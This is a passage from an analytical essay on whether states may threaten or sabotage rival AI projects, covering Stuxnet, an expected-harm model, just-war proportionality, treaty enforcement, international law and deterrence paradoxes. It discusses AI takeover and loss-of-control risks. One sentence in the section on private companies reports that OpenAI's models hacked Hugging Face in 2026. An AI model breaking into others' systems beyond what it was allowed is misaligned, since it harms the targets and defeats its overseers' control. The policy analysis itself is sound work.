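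Centrifuges clearly broke, but even the date of the main damage is uncertain. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, found from international inspectors' reports that Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, more than a tenth of those it had installed. They considered Stuxnet a reasonable explanation but could not rule out bad parts. The *New York Times* article excerpted by D'Ascanio (2015), in *Obama Order Sped Up Wave of Cyberattacks Against Iran*, also reports that Iran lost nearly 1,000 centrifuges, but in the summer of 2010.

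Stuxnet's effect on uranium production is harder to judge. Albright and colleagues found that output rose significantly over the same winter but stayed well below what the machines were designed to produce. The Cato Institute notes that Iran's stockpile of low-enriched uranium grew from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 in 2013, so Stuxnet did not stop the program, though the stockpile might have grown faster without it. A later report from Albright's institute, quoted by the Iran Times, concluded that the attack slowed the plant's expansion without delaying the buildup of uranium. *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (Barzashka 2013) suggests that Stuxnet may have been a net benefit to Iran.

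The official estimate came from the government that had run the operation, which is a reason to give it less weight. Slayton argues that the results were modest because it is hard to break machinery with code. Attackers need to know how engineers run the plant, and much of that is not written down. Sabotaging an AI project might be easier in this respect, since a model consists entirely of data, but recovering would also be easier if the developer has a clean copy.

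Stuxnet took years to prepare, and specialists have had more than a decade to study the results. Their estimates of how long it delayed Iran's nuclear program still differ by a factor of at least six. A government planning to sabotage an AI project would have to estimate the delay before it acted.

### An example with invented numbers

Some arithmetic shows how a threat can pass the test when the sabotage fails it. All the numbers here are invented, and the units of harm are arbitrary. Let *q*₀ be the chance that the rival goes ahead with a dangerous project if nobody threatens it, and *D* the harm to expect from the project if it does. Without a threat, the expected harm is

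*q*₀ × *D*.

A threat changes the chance that the rival goes ahead to *q*₁. If the rival does go ahead, the threatening state carries out its sabotage. This averts a share *d* of the harm from the project but does harm of its own, *S*, which includes the risk of escalation. There is also a chance, *a*, that the state sabotages a harmless project on a false alarm. With the threat, the expected harm is

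*q*₁ × [(1 − *d*) × *D* + *S*] + *a* × *S*.

Suppose that *q*₀ is 0.6, *D* is 100 and *d* is 0.3. The expected harm from doing nothing is then 0.6 × 100 = 60, so the threat passes if it brings the total expected harm below 60. Once the rival has gone ahead, sabotage averts 0.3 × 100 = 30, so carrying out the threat passes only if *S* is below 30.

| | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the rival goes ahead despite the threat (*q*₁) | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
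| Harm done by sabotage (*S*) | 20 | 150 | 150 |
| Chance of a false alarm (*a*) | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Expected harm with the threat | 19 | 125 | 12.5 |
| Does the threat pass? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Does the sabotage pass? | Yes | No | No |

Case 1 might be a threat to corrupt a project's files. The total is 0.2 × (70 + 20) + 0.05 × 20 = 19, less than a third of the total for doing nothing. If the rival goes ahead anyway, the sabotage averts 30 and adds 20. Even if the threat deterred no one and *q*₁ stayed at 0.6, the total would be 0.6 × 90 + 1 = 55, still slightly better than 60. The total for the same sabotage without warning would also be 55, so warning the rival is much better if the rival listens.

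Case 2 might be a threat of missile strikes that the rival does not take very seriously. The total is 0.5 × (70 + 150) + 0.1 × 150 = 125, so the threat is more than twice as bad as doing nothing.

Case 3 involves the same missile strikes, but the rival is almost certain to back down and false alarms are rare. The total is 0.05 × 220 + 0.01 × 150 = 12.5, the lowest of the three, so by this measure it is the best threat. But if the rival did not back down, the government would have to do 150 units of harm to avert 30. Philosophers of nuclear deterrence disagree about whether it is permissible to make such a threat.

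A threat can also fail the test when the sabotage itself would pass. Suppose the threat in case 1 alarms the rival into hurrying, raising *q*₁ to 0.7. The total is then 0.7 × 90 + 1 = 64, which is worse than doing nothing, even though each act of sabotage would still prevent more harm than it caused.

### Who bears the harm

A single total for harm doesn't show who suffers it. The sabotage in case 1 averts a harm of 30 and causes a harm of 20, but McMahan would reject it if the 20 consisted of the deaths of innocent people, since he would not let an army kill 10 innocent people even to save 20. Case 1 is acceptable only if most of the harm falls on people who are liable to it, or consists of things like lost work and money. The government should therefore divide *S* into harm to liable people, harm to everyone else and harm that others do in retaliation, and judge each separately.

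Retaliation is hard to weigh because someone else chooses it. McMahan imagines a country fighting a just war whose enemy threatens to destroy an ally's capital with a nuclear weapon unless it stops. He finds it hard to believe either that the country may ignore the threat or that it must treat the bomb like an earthquake it would set off itself. He favors counting the deaths at a somewhat reduced weight. Suppose that in case 3 the sabotage does 10 units of harm directly and retaliation does the other 140. For the sabotage to pass, the government would have to count the retaliation at less than a seventh of its full weight, since 10 + 140/7 is 30, and that is more than a modest discount. In *Just War Theory and the Russia-Ukraine War*, McMahan applies similar reasoning to Ukraine, arguing that the risk of nuclear escalation may make it wrong to pursue all of the country's aims, even though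 they are just.

Delaying a safe and useful AI could also lead to deaths, if the AI would have found cures for diseases. A saboteur should count these deaths, but he can give them less weight than deaths he causes directly. McMahan compares two strikes, each of which saves 20 civilians. The first kills 10 other civilians. The second kills 10 enemy soldiers who also work as medics and would have saved 10 civilians the next day. He thinks only the second strike is proportionate, because the constraint against killing people is stronger than the constraint against preventing someone from saving them. The saboteur still cannot ignore deaths from a delayed cure, especially if the delay is long and the danger from the project was small.

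In case 1, false alarms add only 1 unit to the total, but that unit falls entirely on people whose project threatened nobody. McMahan holds that proportionality depends on the facts, not on anyone's beliefs, so sabotaging a harmless project is disproportionate even when the evidence against it looked good. That evidence may still excuse the officials.

### How far to trust the numbers

In practice, cases 2 and 3 would be hard to tell apart, because they involve the same sabotage and differ mainly in whether the rival has a 50 percent or a 5 percent chance of going ahead. With *a* at 0.1, the threat passes only if *q*₁ is below about 0.2. Officials who want to make a threat will be inclined to think it will work, but the tabletop exercises MIRI describes, in which both projects kept going despite repeated sabotage, give little support to that belief.

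The benefit of sabotage is about as uncertain. If *d* in case 1 is 0.05 instead of 0.3, the sabotage averts a harm of 5 but causes a harm of 20, so it fails. The threat still passes easily, with a total of 24. A mild threat of cyber sabotage can therefore raise the same moral problem as case 3 if the sabotage would achieve as little as some experts think Stuxnet did.

The most important guess is the risk of war. Suppose *S* in case 3 comes from a 1 percent chance of a war that would do 15,000 units of harm. If the chance is really 7 percent, *S* is 1,050, the total rises to 66.5, and the best of the three threats becomes worse than doing nothing. Nobody knows how to tell a 1 percent chance of such a war from a 7 percent one, because no nuclear power has ever bombed another's data centers. Rendall and colleagues add that miscalculation is to be expected because AI, unlike planes and missiles,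 is hard to count. Two governments can therefore disagree about which is stronger, and both may go to war expecting to win. Secret cyberattacks add to the risk of miscalculation, since a government may not know that its enemy has already compromised its systems.

A speculative danger is also harder to weigh against a definite harm. McMahan points out that a government must discount the harm it fears by the chance that it will not happen, so the less sure it is of the danger, the less harm it may do to prevent it. The government could offset this discount by imagining a bigger catastrophe. To guard against that, it should work out the result using the lowest estimate of *D* that informed critics defend and the highest estimate of *S*. If the threat passes only with the government's own figures, the case for it depends on the government's judgment being better than its critics'.

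The formula also compares the threat only with doing nothing, which is how McMahan defines proportionality. The threat in case 1 is 41 units better than doing nothing, but it would still be wrong if an inspection agreement could prevent as much harm without sabotage.

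## Less harmful means, and who may make the threat

Harming someone to prevent a danger is wrong if a less harmful course would prevent it just as well. Philosophers and lawyers call this the necessity requirement. A homeowner who shoots a burglar violates it if she could safely have locked her bedroom door and called the police, even if the burglar was dangerous enough to make the shooting proportionate.

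The less harmful option is usually also a little less effective. The philosopher Seth Lazar holds that the defender must then ask whether the extra protection is worth the extra harm. Suppose inspections would lower the chance that a project causes a catastrophe from 10 percent to 8 percent, and sabotage would lower it to 7 percent. If the catastrophe is human extinction, the extra percentage point matters a great deal, so the existence of less harmful options does not refute the case for sabotage. But nobody can measure such a difference, and sabotage brings a risk of war that inspections don't.

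Necessity also applies to threats. A government should not threaten to bomb a data center if threatening sanctions, or offering something the rival wants, would work just as well.

### A verified agreement

An agreement that each side could verify would address both domination and loss of control, because it would stop everyone's dangerous projects at once. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written at MIRI, contains a full draft. The United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs using more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and monitors those above 10²². Anyone with more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025), or the equivalent, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. If the coalition's council called for an inspection of a suspicious site,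 the host country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours.

The draft agreement works only if inspectors can tell what chips are doing. Scher and colleagues think it is much easier to check that nobody is training a new model than that nobody is using an existing one for forbidden research. In August 2025 they judged that existing models were not obviously good enough at research for this to matter much. Models have improved enormously since then, so this gap in the inspections is now more serious. The agreement would also delay useful AI and give up the American lead, and its authors concede that the political will for it does not yet exist.

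Whether governments could come to want such an agreement depends partly on what they expect from racing. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) rejects the usual pessimistic picture, in which each state gets a payoff of 3 if neither races and 2 if both do, while a state that races alone gets 4 and its rival gets 0. With those payoffs, each state does better by racing, whatever its rival does.

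Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, reply that a state racing alone may be attacked or lose control of what it builds, so it would do better under mutual restraint. They call this a trust dilemma. Suppose racing alone is worth 2.5 instead of 4. If a state thinks its rival will stop with probability *p*, stopping is worth 3*p* and racing is worth 2.5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so stopping is better if *p* is above 0.8. Inspections could give a state that much confidence without any threats.

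A more detailed model gives less reason for optimism about the present. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, assume that racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, and ask how bad a catastrophe has to seem before a state prefers to pause. If it seems bad enough, both states pause out of self-interest. But when the two are nearly level, each is most tempted to sprint, and the fear of losing can outweigh the fear of catastrophe. Roussel and colleagues think there is currently little room for a moratorium, though they expect more room as governments take the danger more seriously.

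### Restraint, resilience and chips

A government that wants to avoid sabotage can try to make its project less frightening. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, consider how the United States could show that it would not use powerful AI to threaten other nations' survival. It could make public promises that it would be harmed by breaking, write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that govern its AI systems' behavior, or change who in the government may use those systems. Better still, it could make dominating other countries difficult or impossible.

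Promises are hard to believe in this setting. A country that AI has made overwhelmingly powerful may no longer care about penalties that would deter it today, and a future president may not share the intentions of the one who made the promise. But Patell and Guest point out that a rival may be unsure whether domination is possible, whether the United States will become capable of it, and whether it would then want to dominate. Suppose Chinese officials give the first a 50 percent chance, and each of the others a 50 percent chance if the ones before it hold. The chance of all three is then 12.5 percent. If restraint lowered the chance that the United States would want to dominate to 20 percent, the total would fall to 5 percent, which might be enough to dissuade the officials from an attack.

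Only the government with the project can show this restraint, but a frightened rival can ask for it, and should do so before making threats. Restraint would not help with loss of control, because a government cannot make promises on behalf of an AI it no longer controls.

A country can become more resilient without its rival's cooperation. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, a RAND paper, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to make its AI industry harder to disrupt and to develop defenses against AI-enabled weapons. Their strategy draws on the developments that stabilized the Cold War nuclear rivalry, and it does not aim to win the AI race or slow it down. Of all the alternatives, it does the least harm to anyone abroad. It works only if defenses keep up with the weapons, which is doubtful if a rival has superintelligence and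 the defender does not. It might help a country survive a limited AI accident, but it would leave reckless projects running. It also conflicts with MAIM, because a country that protects its data centers makes its rival's threats of sabotage less believable.

Export controls on chips do more to slow a rival. Refusing to sell a rival chips is not an attack, and few people think a government owes its main competitor the best equipment. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), the best Nvidia chip Chinese companies may buy is the second-tier H200, and in November the Commerce Department moved to restrict their use of chips in overseas data centers. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Chinese companies had ordered few H200s because they were trying to build their own chips, and guessed that they were "probably many years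 behind".

The chip controls depend on China staying behind in chipmaking. MLex's *Xi, Trump sidestep chip curbs while reviving AI security talks* (2026) reports that the Chinese government is less anxious to have them lifted as it pursues self-sufficiency. The controls also block harmless uses of AI along with dangerous ones. Because they don't restrict American developers, they address the risk of Chinese domination better than the risk of losing control of AI, which an American project could cause as easily as a Chinese one.

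### The talks since May

At their summit in Beijing in May 2026, President Trump and President Xi agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). Bessent's stated aim at the time, according to Semafor, was to develop best practices for keeping AI models away from "nonstate actors". An earlier meeting, in Geneva in 2024, had stalled. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) advised the two governments to limit themselves to a modest exchange of technical practices and not attempt anything like arms control.

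By late September the governments had agreed to set up a channel for reporting serious AI incidents to each other. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it is unclear which incidents would count or what each side would have to disclose. In Shenzhen in November, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. They expected to meet again in mid-December.

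None of this limits what anyone may build, so the talks are not yet a substitute for sabotage. But a government that is suspicious of a project can use them to ask about it, and a government that attacked without asking could hardly claim it had no alternative.

Supporters of sabotage may answer that talks take years and AI is advancing too fast to wait for them. Necessity does not require a government to try every alternative, only those with a reasonable chance of working in time. But a government can run out of time through its own fault. Around the time of his September meeting with Xi, Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). If the United States rejected limits for that reason and later bombed a Chinese data center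 because it was too late to negotiate, it would bear much of the blame for the lack of time.

### Whether an agreement needs a threat behind it

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that cooperation, perhaps with "carefully crafted deterrence measures", serves every country better than racing. Even if AGI may bring dominance, they say, a race would raise the risk of several catastrophes that would harm the winner too, including a preventive war and an AI takeover. They also question whether the winner would dominate anyone. Finally, they point out that a state's own choices affect whether its rival races, so it should not treat the rival's racing as a given.

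This is a good argument against racing but a weaker one for threatening sabotage, because it compares racing to cooperation, with or without deterrence. Showing that the threat is necessary requires comparing cooperation with the threat to cooperation without it.

Scher and colleagues think the threat is indispensable, and call deterrence "core to the effectiveness of the agreement". Thomas Hobbes made a similar point in 1651, when he wrote that "covenants, without the sword, are but words". The earlier example can be adapted to show how a threat could help. If the prospect of sabotage lowered the value of racing alone from 2.5 to 1.5, a state should stop if it is about 57 percent confident that its rival will stop too, instead of 80 percent. But sanctions that lowered that value as much would have the same effect, so the example supports penalties in general, not specifically force.

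States have often kept arms control agreements without any threat of attack. In 1983 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was building a radar near Krasnoyarsk that violated the treaty limiting missile defenses. It protested for years, and in 1989 the Soviet government admitted the violation and agreed to tear the radar down. But the Soviet Union also ran a huge secret biological weapons program after signing the treaty that banned such weapons, and North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb three years later.

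Such agreements usually hold because if one side cheats, the other can start building again. That remedy might work against a rival that wants dominance, if inspectors notice the cheating early. It is useless against loss of control, because a second dangerous project does not protect anyone from the first. The case that force is necessary is therefore strongest when a state has broken an agreed limit, inspections and sanctions have failed, and the project could cause an irreversible catastrophe. This reasoning does not support threatening force before anyone has offered an agreement, as rivals would under MAIM.

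### The law on threats

Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter forbids states to threaten or use force against another state's territory or political independence. The Charter makes exceptions for action that the Security Council authorizes and, in Article 51, for self-defense "if an armed attack occurs". The Council cannot authorize force against the United States or China, because each has a veto.

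The International Court of Justice explained how the ban on threats works in *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1996), a non-binding advisory opinion requested by the General Assembly. The court reasoned that if a use of force would be illegal, a stated readiness to use it is illegal too. It found that the threat or use of nuclear weapons would generally be unlawful, but it could not decide about an extreme case of self-defense in which a state's survival was at stake. The judges split seven to seven on this point, and the court's president broke the tie.

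A missile strike on a data center in peacetime would almost certainly be an illegal use of force, so explicitly threatening one would be too. Many lawyers accept self-defense against an attack that is about to happen, but few accept it against a danger that may appear years later. After Israel bombed the Osirak reactor in 1981, the Security Council unanimously condemned the raid as a clear violation of the UN Charter. The International Court of Justice has left open whether a state could lawfully use nuclear weapons in self-defense when its survival is at stake. A government that feared domination might appeal to that uncertainty, but training an AI is not an armed attack.

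Cyber sabotage is harder to classify. The *Tallinn Manual*, a study of how international law applies to cyber operations, counts a cyber operation as a use of force if its scale and effects are comparable to those of a physical operation that qualifies as one. The first edition treats Stuxnet as a use of force because it broke machinery, but records disagreement about whether it was an armed attack. Many lawyers would put corrupting a model's files below the level of force because it breaks nothing physical, although the French government has said that an operation without physical effects might qualify.

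Sabotage below that level can still be illegal. States may not coerce each other over matters that each is entitled to decide for itself, and research policy is normally one of them. Many governments also think that damaging systems in another country violates its sovereignty, though the British government has said that there is no such separate rule for cyber operations. A threat may be easier to condemn as coercion than the sabotage itself, because an agency that says "stop your research or we will ruin it" is plainly forcing a decision on the rival government, while one that secretly ruins a training run may not be forcing that government to decide anything.

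An agreement would change the legal position as well as the moral one. When one state breaches an obligation to another, the injured state may take countermeasures, which are acts that would otherwise be illegal. These must be proportionate, aim to make the other state comply, and not involve force. If China broke an agreement with the United States not to automate AI research, limited sabotage of the project might be a lawful countermeasure, but a missile strike would not be.

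Breaking the law is not always wrong, and a government that could prevent human extinction only by an illegal strike would have a strong moral case for it. But the ban on threats protects everyone from governments that are convinced their reasons are good, and a government making this case should expect others to doubt that it is an exception.

### Threats under a treaty

Scher and colleagues propose that states agree in advance on when they may attack a project. Article XII of their draft agreement calls these attacks "Protective Actions", which range from cyber sabotage and the seizure of chips to military strikes. A party could take them only on credible evidence that someone is trying, or is about to try, to build or deploy superintelligence in violation of the agreement. The actions would have to be necessary and proportionate, and parties should treat them as a last resort.

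| | Unilateral threat under MAIM | Protective Actions under Article XII |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the red line? | The threatening state | The parties to the agreement |
| What must come before force? | Nothing, though the escalation ladder starts with milder steps | Measures such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council, except in an emergency |
| What must the attacker explain? | Nothing, and it may act in secret | Its purpose, its targets and its conditions for stopping |
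| When must it stop? | When it chooses | When the coalition certifies that the work has ended, someone verifies that the chips are gone or surrendered, or the attacker decides that the threat is over |
| Who reviews the attack? | Nobody | The agreement's Executive Council |
| May the target's government retaliate? | No promise prevents it | Not if it is a party and the attack followed the rules |

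The treaty version of the threat is much easier to justify against a state that has signed the treaty. If a chemist joins a laboratory whose rules let the safety officer cut the power, he has little to complain about when he ignores the alarm and she cuts it. Likewise, a government that signed Article XII would know the limit, and would have accepted the penalty and promised not to retaliate. The stopping rules would also make it harder for an attacker to go from disabling a project to weakening the country.

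Some of the safeguards are weaker than they look. One party may attack before the others have examined its evidence, because the Council reviews the attack afterward. The draft gives an accused state 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself, in the hope that the accuser will wait. The Council's first members would be the United States and China, so each would help judge its own attacks. Attackers have to limit harm to civilians only "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements", which an impatient commander could read as permission to ignore that harm.

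The more serious difficulty is that Article XII also covers countries that have not signed. Scher and colleagues say that superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone, and cite the right of self-defense in Article 51 of the UN Charter. But a treaty cannot impose duties on countries that have not joined it, and the Charter prevails over any treaty that conflicts with it. The coalition would need a justification for acting against an outsider that did not depend on the treaty. The most likely one is a strong case that the project could cause an irreversible loss of control. It would be fairer to require the Council's approval before any strike on an outsider, and to give countries without frontier projects seats on the Council.

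### Demanding what one will not do

A threat of sabotage includes a demand that the rival stop. If the state making the threat is building the same kind of AI, the rival can challenge that state's right to make the demand. Philosophers call this a question of standing. For example, a chain-smoking father may be correct that his daughter should not smoke, but she has some reason to resent hearing it from him.

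Hypocrisy weakens a state's demand, partly because it suggests a motive other than protecting everyone else, but it does not make sabotage wrong if the sabotage really does protect them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum define a racing state as one whose main aim is to get to AGI first, which leads it to avoid limits on its own work and to try to slow its competitors. By that definition, a state that threatens its rival's project while refusing limits on its own is using the threat as a racing tactic, even if it claims to be acting for humanity.

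Recent American policy has invited that suspicion. Roytburg (2026) reports in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that Trump, on the eve of his September summit with Xi, wrote of AI that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is". Two months later, AsiaOne reports, Bessent said that American laboratories needed to keep their lead as the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models. CNAS's advice to prepare both to stop China's AGI and to steal it would add to the suspicion. A government that plans to steal a technology evidently thinks it worth having, so it could not convincingly say that it had attacked the project because nobody should have the technology.

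Defenders of MAIM can fairly reply that the threats they propose are mutual, so neither side claims a privilege. This works if each government really accepts that its rival may treat its projects the same way. The United States could test its sincerity by asking whether it would consider Chinese sabotage of an American project justified, given the same red line and equally good evidence. If it would call that sabotage an act of war, it is claiming an exemption.

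A state can have standing to threaten a rival's project without first giving up its own. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and few governments would accept that. A state can answer the charge of hypocrisy while giving up far less by offering to stop if the rival also stops, with inspections on both sides. Countries with no frontier projects could make the demand without hypocrisy, though few could enforce it. These countries may also distrust the demand. Roytburg reports that Pakistan told the Security Council in September that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology".

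### Private companies

An AI company would lack the authority to sabotage a competitor or threaten to, even if it had the skill and its executives sincerely believed that the competitor was about to endanger the world. The people who would suffer if a foreign government retaliated did not choose the executives and cannot remove them. The company would also profit from its competitor's failure, so it is badly placed to judge whether the danger is real. In most countries, breaking into the competitor's computers would be a crime.

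Foreign governments might not believe that a company had acted alone. Patell and Guest cite research finding that Chinese military researchers treated Google DeepMind's abilities as an extension of American state power. If an American company sabotaged a Chinese project, the Chinese government might blame the US government, and a few executives would have risked a war that their own government had decided against.

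Private people may use force in some emergencies, as when a bystander knocks a gun out of a man's hand. A company could claim the same right if a disaster were minutes away and no government could act in time. Such cases would be very rare, because companies can usually warn governments, refuse to sell computing power to a reckless developer, or slow their own development. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI asked the Security Council in September for shared international rules, and OpenAI's Sam Altman said his company had slowed its own development before and would do so again.

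Companies may defend their own systems. When OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, Hugging Face fought them off with the help of an open Chinese model, as its chief executive, Clement Delangue, told the Council. If Hugging Face had then broken into OpenAI's data centers and deleted the models, it would have been punishing or disarming another company, which is a job for courts and governments. A government may hire a company to help with sabotage, but the government then has to answer for the operation, and hiring a company doesn't make the sabotage permissible if the government had no right to order it.

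## Whether one may threaten what it would be wrong to do

A threat can prevent great harm even if carrying it out would be wrong, as with the missile strikes in case 3 of the worked example. Philosophers have debated such threats mainly in the context of nuclear weapons. If the Soviet Union had destroyed American cities, destroying Soviet cities in return would have killed tens of millions of people without bringing any Americans back. But the threat to do so may have kept the Soviet Union from attacking. In *The Logic of Deterrence*, Anthony Kenny describes the resulting deadlock between people who say we should get rid of weapons that could not be used in any sane or moral war and people who say we must keep them because nothing else will safely prevent nuclear war.

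A smaller case makes the positions easier to compare. An innkeeper on a remote road learns that an arsonist plans to burn down the inn while its twelve lodgers sleep. The lodgers have nowhere else to go, the police are days away, and nobody can keep watch every night. The arsonist does not care what happens to him, but he loves his brother, who lives nearby and knows nothing of the plan. If the innkeeper threatens to kill the brother should the inn burn, the arsonist will almost certainly give up. But if the inn burns anyway, killing the brother would be murder and would save nobody.

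### The argument from intention

According to the wrongful intentions principle, it is wrong to intend, even conditionally, what one knows would be wrong to do. A conditional intention is an intention to do something if a stated condition is met. If the innkeeper makes his threat sincerely, he has such an intention, and under this principle it is wrong even if the inn never burns.

The principle is hard to deny in ordinary cases. Kavka (1978), in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, points out that if a man sets out to commit murder and his victim dies of a heart attack first, we think him as bad as a murderer. Making the intention conditional seems to change little. If a man resolves to kill his neighbor the next time the neighbor insults him, and the neighbor happens not to do so again, the man is as bad, or nearly as bad, as if he had been insulted and killed him.

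Paul Ramsey, a Methodist theologian at Princeton, applied this kind of reasoning to nuclear deterrence in the 1960s. He imagined a country that ended deaths on the roads by tying a baby to the front bumper of every car. Everyone would drive carefully, perhaps so carefully that no baby was ever harmed. Ramsey thought the scheme would still be wrong because it controls drivers by threatening babies, and he thought the same of controlling a government by aiming missiles at its people.

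The Catholic philosophers John Finnis, Joseph Boyle and Germain Grisez gave the fullest version of the argument in *Nuclear Deterrence, Morality and Realism* (1987). They argued that Western deterrence included a real intention to kill Soviet civilians, and that someone who conditionally intends to kill has already made a murderous choice, since the only thing left undecided is whether the condition will be met. They also thought that good results could not justify the policy, because there was no common scale on which to compare the deaths in a nuclear war with the loss of freedom under Soviet rule. They concluded that the West had to give up its deterrent, even if Soviet domination followed.

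*Deterrence and Deontology* (McMahan, 1985) breaks the argument against nuclear deterrence into three claims: that using nuclear weapons as threatened would be wrong, that it is wrong to intend what it would be wrong to do, and that credible deterrence requires the intention to use them. If all three are true, deterrence is wrong even if it always succeeds.

McMahan rejects the argument, but first he sets aside some weak versions of it. One is that a bad intention is wrong because it makes the bad act more likely. It often does, but deterrence may also make war less likely, and that benefit might outweigh the added risk. Another is that the intention corrupts the people who have it. He finds it bizarre to object to nuclear deterrence because it might be bad for President Reagan or Mrs. Thatcher, when the people with most to lose are those the missiles would kill. The argument therefore depends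 on the claim that the intention is wrong in itself.

### Kavka's paradoxes

Kavka argues that the wrongful intentions principle fails in what he calls a special deterrent situation. A defender is in such a situation if he reasonably and correctly believes four things:

- To prevent an extremely harmful and unjust offense, he probably has to intend to harm innocent people if it occurs.
- The intention would very likely prevent the offense.
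- The offense and the retaliation would both do very great harm, and the retaliation would do about as much as the offense, or less.
- If the offense occurred anyway, he would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate.

A defender who could deter by bluffing is not in Kavka's situation, because he does not need a real intention to carry out the threat. Kavka thinks that a bluff usually has a good chance of working, so such situations are rare. But strategists often said that nuclear deterrence needed a sincere intention, because spies or leaks would expose a bluff. The innkeeper is in a small version of the situation if he cannot lie convincingly, although Kavka has in mind cases where far more than twelve lives are at stake.

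Kavka then assumes that when a very great deal of harm is at stake, one should do whatever has the best expected results. He limits this to cases where people would otherwise suffer serious injustice and there is at most a small risk of doing something inherently evil, such as deliberately killing the innocent. He words the assumption so that people who think such killing is always wrong can accept it, since forming an intention to kill is not yet killing.

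So it can be right to form an intention that would be wrong to carry out. The last condition makes the retaliation wrong. The moral assumption makes forming the intention right, because the intention will probably prevent a catastrophe and carries only a small risk that the defender will have to act on it. Most intentions matter only because of the acts they lead to, but a deterrent intention also has what Kavka calls autonomous effects, which occur whether or not anyone acts on it. The innkeeper's intention makes the arsonist stay home, so the innkeeper wants to have it even if he has no wish to kill the brother.

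A good and rational innkeeper, however, may be unable to form the intention to kill the brother. He can swear that he will do it, but he knows that if the inn burns he will have conclusive reasons not to. If he is disposed to kill anyway, either he does not treat those reasons as conclusive, and so is not good, or he does, and so is not rational. Kavka holds that rationally intending to do something requires a disposition that rests on one's reasons for doing it, and all of the innkeeper's reasons are for having the intention, not for carrying it out.

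Kavka later illustrated the difficulty with a puzzle. An eccentric billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin will make you sick for a day but do no lasting damage. You will get the money in the morning and can keep it whether or not you drink. Forming the intention is harder than it seems, because you know that by the afternoon you will have no reason to drink.

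A vengeful innkeeper would not have this difficulty. Kavka therefore concludes that in some situations a good and rational person cannot do the right thing, though some other people can. This contradicts the natural idea that the right act is the one a good person would do.

A good innkeeper can acquire the intention by making himself worse. He could spend his evenings with men who carry on blood feuds until he cares more about revenge than about the brother's life. Kavka compares this to a lazy student who enrolls at a good college hoping to pick up his classmates' habits. By the same moral assumption, it could be right for a good person to corrupt himself. It could also be wrong for a partly corrupt person to reform, as Kavka suggests may be true of the nuclear powers.

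The philosopher Thomas Nagel called the idea of justifiably sacrificing one's integrity incoherent, since a justified act would leave one's integrity intact. Kavka replies that this is true only if the sacrifice consists in doing something wrong. A person can also sacrifice his integrity by doing something justified that he expects to make him a worse person later.

Kavka does not claim to have solved the problem. He thinks the wrongful intentions principle, taken alone, should have an exception for these cases, but he finds it much harder to accept that virtue can get in the way of right action. His opponents can instead reject his moral assumption, which allows for an absolute ban on killing the innocent but not on intending to kill them. He admits in a footnote that an absolute ban on intending to kill them would block some or all of the paradoxes, and Finnis, Boyle and Grisez hold such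 a view. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether the innkeeper may accept a small chance of becoming a murderer to save twelve people, and Kavka assumes an answer to that question more than he argues for it.

### Gauthier's defense of retaliation

David Gauthier, a philosopher known for trying to base morality on rational self-interest, argued in 1984 that a rational person can carry out such a threat. According to *Retaliation Rationalized* (MacIntosh, 1991), he reasoned that intending to carry out the threat best serves the person's interests, so the intention is rational, and that if an intention is rational, so is the intended act.

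For example, suppose an enemy attack would do a country 100 units of harm, and retaliating would do it another 20, perhaps from fallout. If the country does not intend to retaliate, the chance of attack is 60 percent, and its expected loss is 0.6 × 100 = 60. If it does intend to, the chance falls to 5 percent, and its expected loss is 0.05 × 120 = 6, so intending to retaliate is the better policy. After an attack, however, retaliating would only raise the loss from 100 to 120, so on the usual view of rationality the country should not do it. Gauthier replies that retaliating is part of the policy with the lower expected loss, and that a country certain to abandon that policy after an attack could never have adopted it.

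Gauthier was writing about rationality, but Lewis (1984), in *Devil's bargains and the real world*, argues that if a person's aims are good and urgent enough, the rational way to pursue them is also the moral way. Gauthier's reasoning would then imply that if the innkeeper was right to make the threat, he would be right to kill the brother. This is hard to believe, because the lodgers are already dead and the brother has done nothing.

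Like Kavka, Lewis judges the intention and the act separately. He thinks it may be right to form the intention to retaliate but wrong to act on it later, and he sees no inconsistency because these are two actions. In his view, an officer who protects his country by becoming willing to massacre civilians is a strange mixture of good and evil, and only someone who believes in a last judgment needs a single verdict on him.

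Lewis also gives the best reply for Gauthier's side. An intention has to include a desire that would move the person to act, so anyone who gives himself the intention also gives himself a desire that the act would satisfy. Lewis answers that the act would be rational only in a minimal sense, because it would satisfy that one desire at the expense of all the others.

Brams and Kilgour, who study deterrence with game theory, think Gauthier's calculation makes sense only if a prior commitment guarantees retaliation. In that case the country has no decision to make after the attack, so the question of whether it should retaliate does not arise.

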